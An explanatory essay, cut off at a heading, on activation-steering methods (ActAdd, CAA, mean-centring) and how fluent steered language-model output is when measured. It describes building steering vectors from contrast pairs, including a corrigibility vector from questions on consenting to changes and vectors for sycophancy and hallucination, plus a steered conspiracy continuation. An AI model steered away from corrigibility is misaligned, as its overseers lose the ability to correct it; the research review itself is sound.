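# Why adding the activation difference between two prompts steers a third prompt and leaves the text fluent

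## What is added to what, and why fluent output is surprising

Activation addition, or ActAdd, changes what a language model writes without altering its weights or the wording of its prompt. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. ActAdd records the activations on two short prompts, subtracts the second set from the first, and adds the difference to the model's activations partway through its processing of a third, unrelated prompt. The continuation of the third prompt then tends to lean toward whatever distinguishes the first prompt from the second. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and developed it mainly on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is small by present standards.

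Their opening example uses the prompt "I hate you because". Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." After the researchers added the difference between its activations on "Love" and on "Hate", it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The researchers picked that sentence from 30 samples because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without any swearing. They thought the best of three would have been enough if they had accepted swearing. They picked each of their later demonstrations from three samples. One uses the same prompt and the same pair of words, with the difference multiplied by 5 and added before layer 6. The unsteered text begins "you're a coward" and the steered text begins "you're a wonderful person". The steered sample is mawkish but grammatical, and goes on for several more sentences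 about not wanting to be alone.

There was selection at other stages too. Turner and colleagues tried out various pairs of prompts until they had some that worked. They ended up with 12 additions that each seemed to show a distinct ability of the method, and dropped one of these because its first three completions were unimpressive. Examples gathered in this way establish that steering can happen and give a feel for what it looks like. They give no idea of how often it happens. It is somewhat reassuring that the same pair, at the same layer and strength, also worked on Llama-1-13B, a larger model from Meta, which continued "you are the best person in my life". (Even there the unsteered sample had got round to love by its second sentence, and several other pairs failed to carry over to that model.)

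### From a prompt to the next word

To see what the method interferes with, it helps to follow GPT-2-XL through an ordinary run.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens and puts a marker in front, so "I hate you because" takes up five positions, with the marker at position 0 and the four words after it. The splits can be odd, as when "Hate" on its own becomes "H" and "ate" while "Love" on its own stays a single token.

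For each token, GPT-2-XL looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and the rest of the model keeps adding to it. The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, each with an attention block followed by a feedforward block. Each block computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so the stream just before layer 20 is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks in layers 0 to 19. "Activation" here means the stream's value at one position just before one layer, and a "forward pass" is one complete run from embeddings to prediction.

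*Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) compares the model to a Turing machine whose tape is the information held at each token position. Feedforward blocks change each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and in GPT-2 it moves information only forwards, so the stream at "because" can take in information from "hate", but not the reverse. Arora also points out that depth limits this movement, since a model with 12 layers can move information between positions only 12 times. Anything that enters GPT-2-XL just before layer 6 therefore has 42 layers left in which to spread to later positions.

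The model applies layer normalisation before each block and once more at the end. This rescales the stream's vector to a standard length, which for 1,600 numbers is the square root of 1,600, or 40, and then applies some learned adjustments. Each block's input therefore depends on the direction of the stream's vector but not on its overall size. If someone adds a very large vector to the stream, the next block still gets an input of the usual length, but the added vector makes up most of it.

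After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

Some of the tidiness in the examples above probably comes from the sampler. Turner and colleagues fixed its settings before their experiments, and it drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 30 per cent of the probability. Such a strict cut-off keeps odd words out of any model's text, steered or not. The team later asked an outside researcher, who did not know their settings, to find good ones for the unmodified model. The researcher chose a looser cut-off of 50 per cent and a lower temperature, which sharpens the probabilities before the draw. All the demonstrations still worked with those settings, and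 the team thought they looked better.

### The operation

The whole intervention fits on one line:

h ← h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation of the third prompt, the one being steered, and h₊ and h₋ are the activations of a contrast pair, two prompts that differ mainly in the property to be steered. All three activations come from the same layer, called the injection layer. The difference in brackets is the steering vector, and the coefficient c sets its strength.

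Turner and colleagues give the procedure as a short algorithm, illustrated here with "Love" minus "Hate". Since "Hate" takes two tokens and "Love" only one, they first pad "Love" with a space to make the prompts equally long. They run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream just before layer 6. Then they subtract one stream from the other at each position, which gives "Love" minus "H" at position 1 and the space minus "ate" at position 2. The second difference probably also holds some of the contrast between the two words, because attention has had six layers in which to carry "H" over to "ate" and "Love" over to the space. They multiply both differences by 5. They then start a forward pass on "I hate you because", stop it before layer 6, add the two scaled vectors to the streams at "I" and "hate", and let the other 42 layers run as usual.

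The method adds nothing directly to the streams at "you" and "because". The weights don't change, and the team needs only forward passes, with no training run. They can compute the steering vector once and reuse it on any number of prompts.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy example from Turner and colleagues, where each position holds one number instead of the real model's 1,600. The example steers the prompt "I love dogs" toward weddings. It leaves out the second prompt of the pair, so the table adds one, a blank space. All the values are made up.

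| Just before layer 6 | Marker | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered prompt, "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| First prompt of the pair, "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Second prompt of the pair, a space | −10 | 6 | | |
| Steering vector | 0 | 30 | | |
| Steered prompt after adding, coefficient 1 | −10 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Steered prompt after adding, coefficient 2 | −10 | 80 | 35 | 5 |

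The difference at the marker is always zero, whatever numbers we invent for the example. Every prompt begins with the same marker, and attention has nothing earlier to bring in, so the marker's activation is identical in all three runs and the subtraction cancels it. At position 1, the model now continues from 50 instead of the 20 it had computed. In the real model, the addition changes 1,600 numbers this way, raising some and lowering others.

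The user still has to choose the two prompts, the injection layer, the coefficient, and the position at which the added vectors start. The paper always starts them at the front of the text, but the other choices vary a good deal between demonstrations. Adding "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" before layer 6 with a coefficient of 15 turned the continuation of a death threat into a compliment about someone's acting. After "Bush did 9/11 because" minus a row of spaces was added before layer 23 with a coefficient of only 1, the model placed Barack Obama's birth in "a secret CIA prison". A later variant, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the difference over many contrast pairs and adds it at every position after the user's prompt.

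Both the arithmetic and the idea of a steering vector had precedents. Researchers working on image models had subtracted the average encoding of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones and added the resulting "smile vector" to other faces. For text, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had steered a small GPT-2, but they used gradient descent to find each vector, keeping the model's weights fixed and maximizing the probability of a particular sentence.

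ActAdd is puzzling because of how its vector is produced. A person picks two prompts, a layer and a coefficient, perhaps after a few attempts, and the 1,600 numbers at each position come from what the model computes on those two prompts. Nobody tunes them to fit the prompt they are added to. By contrast, a vector found by search may work simply because the search continued until it found something the later layers respond to.

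### Why this might have produced gibberish

Suppose someone paused a payroll program mid-run, added to its memory the difference between the memory contents of two other runs, and let it finish. Nobody would expect a usable payslip. Turner and colleagues make the same general point about programs and ask why a transformer should be different.

The worry can be put more exactly. Call the first six layers f and the remaining 42 layers g. On an ordinary text x the model computes g(f(x)), and training fitted g to the kinds of input that f produces. Under steering, g instead receives

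f(x) + 5 (f("Love") − f("Hate"))

with the vectors lined up from the front of the text. Training never presented g with sums like this or rewarded it for coping with them. There is probably no prompt that would produce one, either. A token is present or absent, and no way of writing a prompt puts five helpings of "Love" and minus five of "Hate" on top of the word "I". The usual name for such an input is an off-distribution activation, one unlike those that ordinary text produces. Neural networks have no general obligation to behave sensibly when they get one, and Turner and colleagues write that they were surprised to find that forward passes combine in this way.

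The additions are large, so the text does not stay fluent just because they are too small to do damage. Turner and colleagues found that the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at a coefficient of 1, was broadly similar in length to the stream it joins. They used it at a coefficient of 10. By their rough estimate, about 90 per cent of the next block's input at the altered positions then comes from the steering vector, and the rest from the prompt.

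The payroll comparison exaggerates in one respect, because a transformer's own blocks also add vectors to the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL they do so 96 times in every forward pass, so the later layers already operate on sums. An ordinary program isn't built to work this way. But although the operation is familiar, the added vector still comes from a different text, and it is added to the activations of whichever words come first in the prompt.

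Fluent steered text raises four separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is whether the text is still fluent when measured on more than a few chosen samples. If it is, the second is how the vector affects the output, since it is added at "I" and "hate" while the model predicts the next word from the stream at "because". The third is why one direction works on so many prompts that were not used to make it. Turner and colleagues also applied a love-minus-hate vector to film reviews and to prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, and it moved the text in the intended direction there too. The fourth is why so much of the prompt's content survives. A model could write fluently about love while ignoring the prompt, but the steered continuations of "I hate you because" mostly still give a reason, and the reason is still about "you".

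## What the subtraction removes and what it leaves

The activation on the word "Love" holds much more than love. The same 1,600 numbers also reflect the word's position, its spelling and its capital letter, and a good part of the vector is much the same whatever the text. One rough way to sort this out is to write the activation as a sum of four parts:

h = b + s + p + e

Here b is common to all text at that layer, s comes from format and position, p is the property that someone wants to steer, and e is everything else about the particular prompt. If both prompts of a contrast pair have the same format, b and s are equal in the two runs, and the subtraction leaves

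h₊ − h₋ = (p₊ − p₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

This is an idealisation. The parts of a real activation may not simply add up, and nobody can measure them separately. But treating the activation as a sum leads to predictions, and some of them hold up fairly well.

Suppose an activation had only four numbers, one for each part. In a real model, each part would be spread over all 1,600 numbers. The values below are made up. The last column is the love number divided by the length of the whole vector.

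| | Common to all text | Format and position | Love versus hate | Accidental | Share that is love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| "Hate" | 20 | 4 | −3 | −1 | |
| A space | 20 | 3 | 0 | −1 | |
| "Love" minus a space | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 69% |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 89% |

Subtracting the activation for a space already removes the largest component. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" instead also removes the rest of the format's contribution, and it doubles the love component because the two words have opposite signs on it. It does not remove accidental associations, which for these two words might include the fact that "Love" opens many song titles.

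Much of the useful difference that remains after the subtraction seems to be something the early layers compute from the words, beyond the difference between the words' embeddings. Turner and colleagues tested this with "Anger" minus "Calm", which they normally record and add before layer 20. When they added the difference between the embeddings there instead, they noticed no more anger than in unsteered text. The difference recorded before layer 2 sometimes produced anger. Because activation vectors grow longer as they pass through the model, the team also multiplied the layer-2 vector by about 2.9 to match the length of the usual one. That helped, but the vector still seemed weaker than the one from layer 20. The team judged these effects by reading completions, so the comparison is imprecise.

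### "Love" without "Hate"

Turner and colleagues also tried adding only "Love" before layer 6, with a coefficient of 10, and the completions were not very loving. Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate", with a coefficient of 5, produced the affectionate text described earlier. Even subtracting a space instead of "Hate" helped, and in the team's experience such pairs also damaged the model's abilities less than adding one prompt alone.

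The toy numbers illustrate a possible reason. Suppose the activation at "I" in the steered prompt is (20, 4, 0, 5). Adding ten times "Love" gives (220, 44, 30, 25), while adding five times "Love" minus "Hate" gives (20, 4, 30, 20). Both additions contribute 30 units of love. But after layer normalisation, the effect depends on love's share of the vector's length, which is about 13 per cent in the unpaired case and 72 per cent in the paired one. The share is smaller in the unpaired case because most of that addition only marks the input as text.

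The "Love" experiment is weak evidence for pairing because it consists of a few completions of one prompt and because the coefficient differs between the two conditions. Later work on the common part, described below, provides better evidence.

The space that pads "Love" matters for a similar reason. Without it, position 2, where the steered prompt has "hate", would receive minus five times the whole activation of "ate". In the toy example, that would add −100 in the first column, which is the common part with its sign reversed. Turner and colleagues got better results with the padding. They suggest that it may subtract a shared bias, though not exactly, because the space also carries some information from "Love".

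They also found that spaces worked best as the neutral text to subtract and that GPT-2's end-of-text marker worked poorly. The marker may have worked poorly because its activation is unlike those of ordinary words, which would make it a bad estimate of what those activations have in common.

Lining the prompts up position by position also helps the subtraction remove the effect of position. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's position. When "Love" and "H" are both at position 1, this vector is the same for both, so it cancels if we subtract before the first layer. Later layers may combine it with the word in ways that don't cancel.

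### The untouched first position

Because the marker's activation is the same in every prompt and cancels, a paired addition leaves position 0 exactly as it was.

An unpaired addition does change the marker's stream. Adding ten times "Love" also adds ten times the marker's activation to the marker's own stream, which makes the stream eleven times as long without changing its direction. Layer normalisation removes the extra length from the input to each later block, so the block produces its usual output. But the block adds that output to a vector eleven times too long, so the later layers can hardly change the vector's direction.

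Counterbalanced pairs may keep the text fluent partly because they leave the first token (position 0) unchanged. Many transformers have unusually large activations there, and later positions direct a heavy share of their attention to it. This explanation is still a conjecture. Adding "Love" alone differs from adding "Love" minus "Hate" at both position 0 and position 1, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each position. Adding unpaired "Love" only at position 1 would be a simple test.

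Removing the common part also helps in experiments that add the vector at the last token of the prompt and not at the first, which is some evidence that position 0 doesn't fully explain the benefit.

### Activations sit away from zero

Those experiments come from *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the observation that a model's activations cluster some distance from zero, so their average is a sizeable vector. The average over a set of fantasy stories, for example, is mostly this common offset, plus a smaller part related to fantasy.

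The authors write each activation in a set of example texts as

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the property the examples share, αᵢ is how strongly example i shows it, b is the offset, and vᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that example. If the peculiarities are independent and average to zero, the mean over many examples approaches αf + b, with α the average strength. A mean over a sample of general training text approaches b. Subtracting the second mean from the first leaves αf, a steering vector that needs no opposite. This is mean-centring, and it is useful because a genre, unlike love, has no obvious counterpart to subtract.

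For each genre, the researchers ranked GPT-2-XL's vocabulary by how well each token's vector lined up with the genre vector at layer 29. Without centring, the top five tokens for fantasy, science fiction and sports were all "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". The three uncentred vectors evidently pointed in nearly the same direction, which had little to do with any genre. With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", science fiction gave "humankind" and "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious" and "cheering".

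Centring also improved the vectors' effect on model output. The researchers had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments while they steered it with the average activation on a set of loving texts. With settings tuned separately for each method, the centred vector reduced toxicity more than the uncentred one. This comparison is fairer than the one Turner and colleagues made with "Love" alone. In another test, the researchers used vectors to try to make the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J carry out tasks such as naming a country's capital. Accuracy over six tasks at layer 15 was 45.7 per cent with centring and 29.2 per cent without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

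Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that counterbalanced subtraction may be a form of mean-centring, which removes the average offset that activations share. That fits the finding that subtracting the activations for even a single space helps. The offset can't be the full explanation, though, because centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and the size of the offset at a layer did not seem to predict how much centring helped there.

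Researchers still use versions of this method when they lack matched pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, describes subtracting the mean over the whole dataset from the mean over samples that show a behaviour. Because the whole dataset includes those samples, the resulting vector is shorter than the difference between samples with and without the behaviour, but it points the same way. If a quarter of the samples show the behaviour, the vector is three quarters as long. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation on "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracts the mean over 152 neutral words. Averaging over 152 words instead of using one space keeps the quirks of any single word from having much effect.

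### Averaging over many pairs

Mean-centring addresses the common part but not the accidental part. With a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", we can't separate the difference in meaning from the other differences between the words. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) average the activation differences over hundreds of pairs. They tested this method, CAA, on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

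Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. One question about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and answer B is "No, I don't consent to this change". The researchers make two prompts from this, one ending in "(A" and the other in "(B", each with its closing bracket. They run the model on both and record the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the mean difference over all n questions:

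v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, letter of the wanted answer) − a(question, letter of the opposite answer)]

where a is the activation at one chosen layer. The number of questions ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and for hallucination. Most came from an evaluation set that Anthropic had published, while GPT-4 wrote the ones on hallucination and refusal. Before steering, the researchers also rescaled the vectors so that those for different behaviours had the same length.

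The activation at an answer letter such as A can carry information about corrigibility because the model has already processed the question and both answers by that point, and attention can bring in what the letter stands for. When the researchers let Llama continue after a letter, it typically justified the answer it had supposedly picked. The two prompts in each pair are identical up to the letter, so topic, wording and position can contribute little to the difference between their activations.

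The subtraction also leaves a difference between the answer letters. For the slang question, the result contains both "consents minus refuses" and "A minus B". Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. Varying which letter marks the wanted answer can cancel the letter difference. If A marks it in a share q of the questions, the mean keeps (2q − 1) times "A minus B", which is zero for an even split and a fifth of the letter difference for a 60–40 split. The researchers report randomising the letters in their tests of general ability, but don't say how the letters are distributed in the questions that they use to build the vectors.

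If the accidental differences are independent from question to question and favour no direction, their average over n pairs is typically 1/√n times as long as a single one. That is about a seventeenth for 290 pairs and a thirty-second for 1,000. Suppose the wanted difference has length 1 in every pair and the accidental difference has length 3, at right angles to it. With one pair, the wanted part is 32 per cent as long as the whole vector. With 100 pairs, the accidental part shrinks to 0.3, and the wanted part is 96 per cent as long as the whole vector.

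The subtraction leaves some effects of the prompt format. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built CAA vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in distinctly different directions, although they steered about equally well overall. If format were a separate part that cancelled, the vectors should have been nearly the same. Apparently the model represents the contrast somewhat differently in each format, and there is more than one usable direction.

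### What varies together with the property

Averaging removes only the differences that cancel out across pairs. Anything that accompanies the wanted property more often than not stays in the mean, however many pairs there are.

Image models show this nicely because the unwanted part is visible. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, ran an online service that used a smile vector to add smiles to photographs of faces or take them away. Taking away a smile also made the face look more male. In his training data, a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, about 40 per cent of the men smiled and 53 per cent of the women did, going by his table. (His text gives 42 and 58 per cent, but those are the shares of men and women in the collection.)

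Men make up 35 per cent of the smiling faces and 48 per cent of the unsmiling ones. If the effects of smiling and gender add, the smile vector contains about an eighth of the difference between the average woman and the average man. Using ten times as many photographs with the same proportions would not change this fraction. White fixed the problem by duplicating photographs until men and women were equally represented in both groups.

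His other examples are less straightforward. Three quarters of the smiling faces had an open mouth, compared with less than a quarter of the other faces. White balanced this too and got separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth. But an open mouth is arguably part of many smiles, so whether to remove it depends on what the user wants from a smile vector.

Blur was harder, because people had tended to label dark photographs as blurry, and subtracting the resulting vector made pictures brighter as well as sharper. CelebA had no brightness label to balance on, so White blurred a large set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the mean encoding of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each photograph and its copy differed only in blur, which is the ideal for a contrast pair.

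Unintended differences are harder to spot in text. In the slang question, the corrigible answer begins with "Yes". If most of the corrigibility questions are like that, averaging doesn't cancel the difference between yes and no, and part of the corrigibility vector is just agreement.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that CAA vectors worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter or position, which varied between datasets. The vector for one corrigibility dataset worked better when the wanted answer was B, and the vector for a self-awareness dataset worked better when it was A. The paper's hypothesis is that the vectors encode these spurious factors along with the behaviour. The factors explained much of the variation in steering in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

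*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler case. Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and someone tries to build a vector for good reasoning by subtracting the activations on its failures from those on its successes. If nearly all the failures have the same correct label, the difference is mostly a preference for the other label. Steering with it can then override the model's answer without improving its reasoning. The paper's possible remedies are to balance the successes and failures within each label, remove the directions that the unembedding uses to score the label words, or swap the labels in the template. The first and last apply White's approach for faces to words, and they also depend on someone having thought of the confound beforehand.

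### Is the mean the best choice?

There are other ways to get a direction from a set of pairs, but Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is best in one sense. If you add the same vector v to the activation on each negative example, choosing the mean difference as v minimises the average squared distance to the positive partners. This follows from the fact that a mean minimises squared error. The result concerns distances between activations and doesn't guarantee anything about the generated text.

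They then compared methods on seven behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The main alternatives to the mean difference were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and a classifier trained to tell positive examples from negative ones. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference did best on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, it reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 for the classifier and 68 for PCA of the differences.

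The way the pairs are built can explain PCA's trouble. If the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A in half the pairs and B in the rest, the behaviour contributes the same thing to every difference, while the letter's contribution changes sign from one half to the other. The direction of greatest variation, which PCA picks out, may then be the letter. Im and Li found that the difference between positive and negative corrigibility examples was almost at right angles to the PCA vector, as we would expect if PCA had picked up the letter or something similar.

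The classifier's worse result is less clear-cut. Its vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and the researchers tried multipliers only up to 3, so length probably explains some of the gap. *Steering Awareness* avoids this problem by rescaling all vectors to the same length before comparing extraction methods. When GPT-4 rated open-ended answers for the behaviour, the mean difference ranked first on only four of the seven behaviours and the classifier on the other three. The classifier had a large lead on corrigibility, 7.58 points to 2.28, which is hard to reconcile with its shorter vector.

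The mean difference is still a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it because it is simpler and well supported.

These comparisons have a serious gap as evidence about fluency. Im and Li measured how far each vector moved the behaviour but not whether the text still read well, so a method can score higher by pushing harder. For its concept score, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, instructs the judge to look for the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the benchmark's ratings to argue that sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, can beat simpler methods after all. It plots the concept rating separately from an aggregate rating, which is sensible because barely readable text could still score well on the concept.

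## How fluent steered text is when measured

The steered samples that Turner and colleagues published include several kinds of failure. When they tried to make GPT-2-XL follow the word "goose" with a special phrase, the grammar broke down ("in thewannabe I'm going to get my hands up"). With a vector for constant talk about weddings, a narrator who goes up to a friend ends up introducing an episode of something called Wedding Season, which is grammatical but abandons the original scene. The "Bush did 9/11" vector replaced Obama's correct birthplace with a false one. A vector meant to keep injuries out of a story about a rock flying at a child produced a rock that "was never talked about", which is grammatical and on topic but makes no sense as the next event.

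"Coherent" can mean the absence of any of these faults. Researchers use different measures for them, and each measure has a blind spot.

| What "coherent" can mean | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound grammar | Perplexity of the steered text under another model | Repetition and bland nonsense, which are easy to predict |
| Staying on topic | Similarity between prompt and continuation, or a relevance score from a judge model | Whether an on-topic text makes sense |
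| Retained knowledge | Factual questions with a one-word or one-letter answer | Anything that goes wrong later in a longer answer |
| A sensible whole answer | A coherence score from a judge model | Which fault caused a low score |

Perplexity needs a definition because it turns up in two roles. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers can measure the steered model's perplexity on text that somebody else wrote, which tests whether steering has made its predictions worse. They can also measure another model's perplexity on text that the steered model wrote, which tests whether that text resembles ordinary writing. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

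### Weddings and shipping

In its main 2023 test, the ActAdd team measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted existing sentences with and without a steering vector, made by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings". To get the sentences, they asked GPT-4 for two summaries of one to two pages each, one on recent trends in the wedding industry and one on the shipping industry, and split them up. A vector that works without doing harm should make the wedding sentences more likely under the model and the shipping sentences no less likely.

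The team scored sentences instead of whole essays because the vector changes only the first position or two. Nearly every token in a long essay is far from the change, so averaging would hide any damage. They also excluded the predictions made at the positions the vector directly modifies, because they knew those predictions were strange. They argued that nobody samples from those positions in normal use, since the next word comes from the end of the prompt. This exclusion is fair for ActAdd, but it would leave nothing to score for CAA, which modifies every position that the model generates from.

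With the vector added before layer 16 at a coefficient of 1, the perplexity ratio (steered perplexity divided by unsteered) was 0.875 for the wedding sentences and 0.994 for the others. In other words, the typical probability of a token rose by about 14 per cent in wedding sentences and hardly moved elsewhere. A Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread behaved much as the shipping essay did. (Adding the vector in the earliest layers did make unrelated sentences less expected, and so did simply typing "weddings" in front of them.)

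GPT-4's essays are slightly odd test text, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A vector might improve predictions on the essays just by correcting a general mismatch with that training data. Turner and colleagues later repeated the test on 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Half of these documents contained at least one of nine wedding words. The vector improved predictions more on documents with more of these words, and predictions on unrelated text stayed about as good as before.

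In a sample of 500 of these documents, "bride" became about five times as likely on average. The probability of "Image" fell most, by about 30 per cent. The tokens whose probability rose most also include "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings. The steered model also became worse at predicting runs of null characters. The team couldn't explain why and removed such runs from the test data, so the headline numbers omit at least one side effect of the vector, though it hardly matters for readable prose.

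### Where the change in probability goes

A ratio near 1 could conceal many errors that cancel out, so the team also looked at a single prediction in detail. The prompt was "I'm excited because I'm going to a", and the vector and settings were as before. They measured the change with KL divergence, which adds up one term for every token in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(steered) × log [p(steered) / p(unsteered)]

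The token "wedding" contributed 0.781. The next largest contribution was 0.024, from "br", which begins "bridal". "Wedding" with a capital letter contributed 0.004, and tokens such as "church" and "ceremony" contributed 0.003 each. For scale, a token whose probability rose from 3.4 to 34 per cent would contribute 0.78.

This is good evidence that the vector raised the probability of the right word, but weaker evidence that it did no harm elsewhere. A token that loses probability has a negative term in the sum, so it can never appear among the top contributors, however much it loses. The probability that "wedding" gained came from other words, including "game", "show", "conference" and "movie". Those losses are harmless here, because someone who is excited about a wedding is probably not on the way to a conference. The prompt was also favourable, since "wedding" was already a likely continuation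 before steering.

A test on restaurant reviews gave a less clear result. The team sampled 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews of one Las Vegas buffet, grouped by star rating, and split them into sentences. They then added a vector for "worst" minus a space. Across almost all layers and coefficients, perplexity fell most or rose least on sentences from negative reviews, followed by neutral and then positive ones, which is the desired order. But from about layer 5 onwards, at a coefficient of 1, perplexity fell on all three groups, so the vector made even positive reviews more predictable to the model.

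This is evidence against hidden damage, as the team concluded. It also means that the "worst" vector is less specific than the "weddings" vector. This may be because "worst" indicates that the text is somebody's opinion, which helps the model predict any review, since a single sentence taken from a review provides little other context.

All these tests are limited because the steered model predicts each token from text that a person or GPT-4 wrote, rather than from its own output, so one bad prediction can't lead to another. Most of the tests also used a coefficient of 1, while most of the demonstrations used between 3 and 15. The team acknowledged that steering had probably damaged the model's abilities in some of the demonstrations.

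### Text that the steered model writes

Turner and colleagues tested generated text from two larger Meta models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. They used the love-minus-hate vector to make continuations less toxic and to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They measured disfluency as the perplexity of each continuation given its prompt, computed with an older OpenAI model, davinci-002. Relevance is the similarity between numerical summaries of the prompt and the continuation, with a maximum of 1. Each cell in the table gives the number for the unsteered model first, then the steered one.

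| Task and model | Result of steering | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, OPT | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | 0.369 → 0.329 |
| Toxicity, LLaMA-3 | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 0.391 → 0.365 |
| Share turned negative, OPT | 0.175 → 0.432 | 8.95 → 24.2 | 0.430 → 0.387 |
| Share turned negative, LLaMA-3 | 0.138 → 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 | 0.437 → 0.354 |
| Share turned positive, OPT | 0.445 → 0.564 | 9.38 → 20.95 | 0.423 → 0.363 |
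| Share turned positive, LLaMA-3 | 0.417 → 0.669 | 6.09 → 15.2 | 0.426 → 0.275 |

For each model, disfluency rose most where steering changed the text most. On the toxicity task, LLaMA-3 lost almost no fluency but became only about 5 per cent less toxic. When the vector made a quarter more of LLaMA-3's continuations positive, their perplexity rose two and a half times. So in some of the cases where the text stayed nearly as fluent as before, steering had little effect.

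Some of the measured loss of fluency is unavoidable. A review that praises a film and then turns against it halfway through is surprising however well it is written, so it will have a higher perplexity under any model and score as less similar to its opening. Neither measure can distinguish this kind of surprise from bad writing.

The paper compares these scores with much worse ones for other methods, such as a disfluency of 54.3 for prompting OPT to be less toxic. This comparison is unfair, and the unsteered model is a better baseline, because the other methods' figures mostly come from papers that sampled from the whole probability distribution, while the ActAdd runs used the strict cut-off described earlier.

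Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of fluency when text is dull or repetitive. One angry continuation from GPT-2-XL reads "that's what I'm saying, and that's what I said", and then continues in a similar way. A model that has read the first half can easily predict the second, so repetition lowers perplexity.

### Facts and multiple-choice questions

To check whether steering damages knowledge, Turner and colleagues used ConceptNet, a collection of nearly 30,000 sentences with the last word missing, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove" (the answer is "water"). They counted how often the right word was among GPT-2-XL's top K predictions, for various values of K, with and without the wedding vector. The difference was negligible, which suggests that a mild vector does little damage to knowledge of an unrelated subject. They did not test reasoning, and they reported no matching test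 for the stronger vectors.

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They drew ten questions from each subject, reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer, and recorded the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the right one. The average was 0.63 without steering. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 when they added or subtracted vectors for seven behaviours at layer 14 with a multiplier of 1. They concluded that CAA does not significantly affect performance.

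The largest drop, from 0.63 to 0.57, came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which one would not expect to make a model worse at facts. Guessing between the two options would score 0.5, so the model lost nearly half of its margin above chance. Subtracting the sycophancy vector gave 0.58. These scores are average probabilities, so the drops may partly reflect lower confidence in answers that the model would still have picked. Five of the seven vectors raised the score by 0.01 or 0.02 when added, but with only 570 questions, changes that small could be noise.

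MMLU doesn't measure whether a steered paragraph reads well, so Panickssery and colleagues used human readers and GPT-4 to judge this. By both assessments, larger multipliers made open-ended answers worse. The published answers are fluent partly because the team then limited the multipliers to a range in which quality held up.

### Fifty behaviours at one layer

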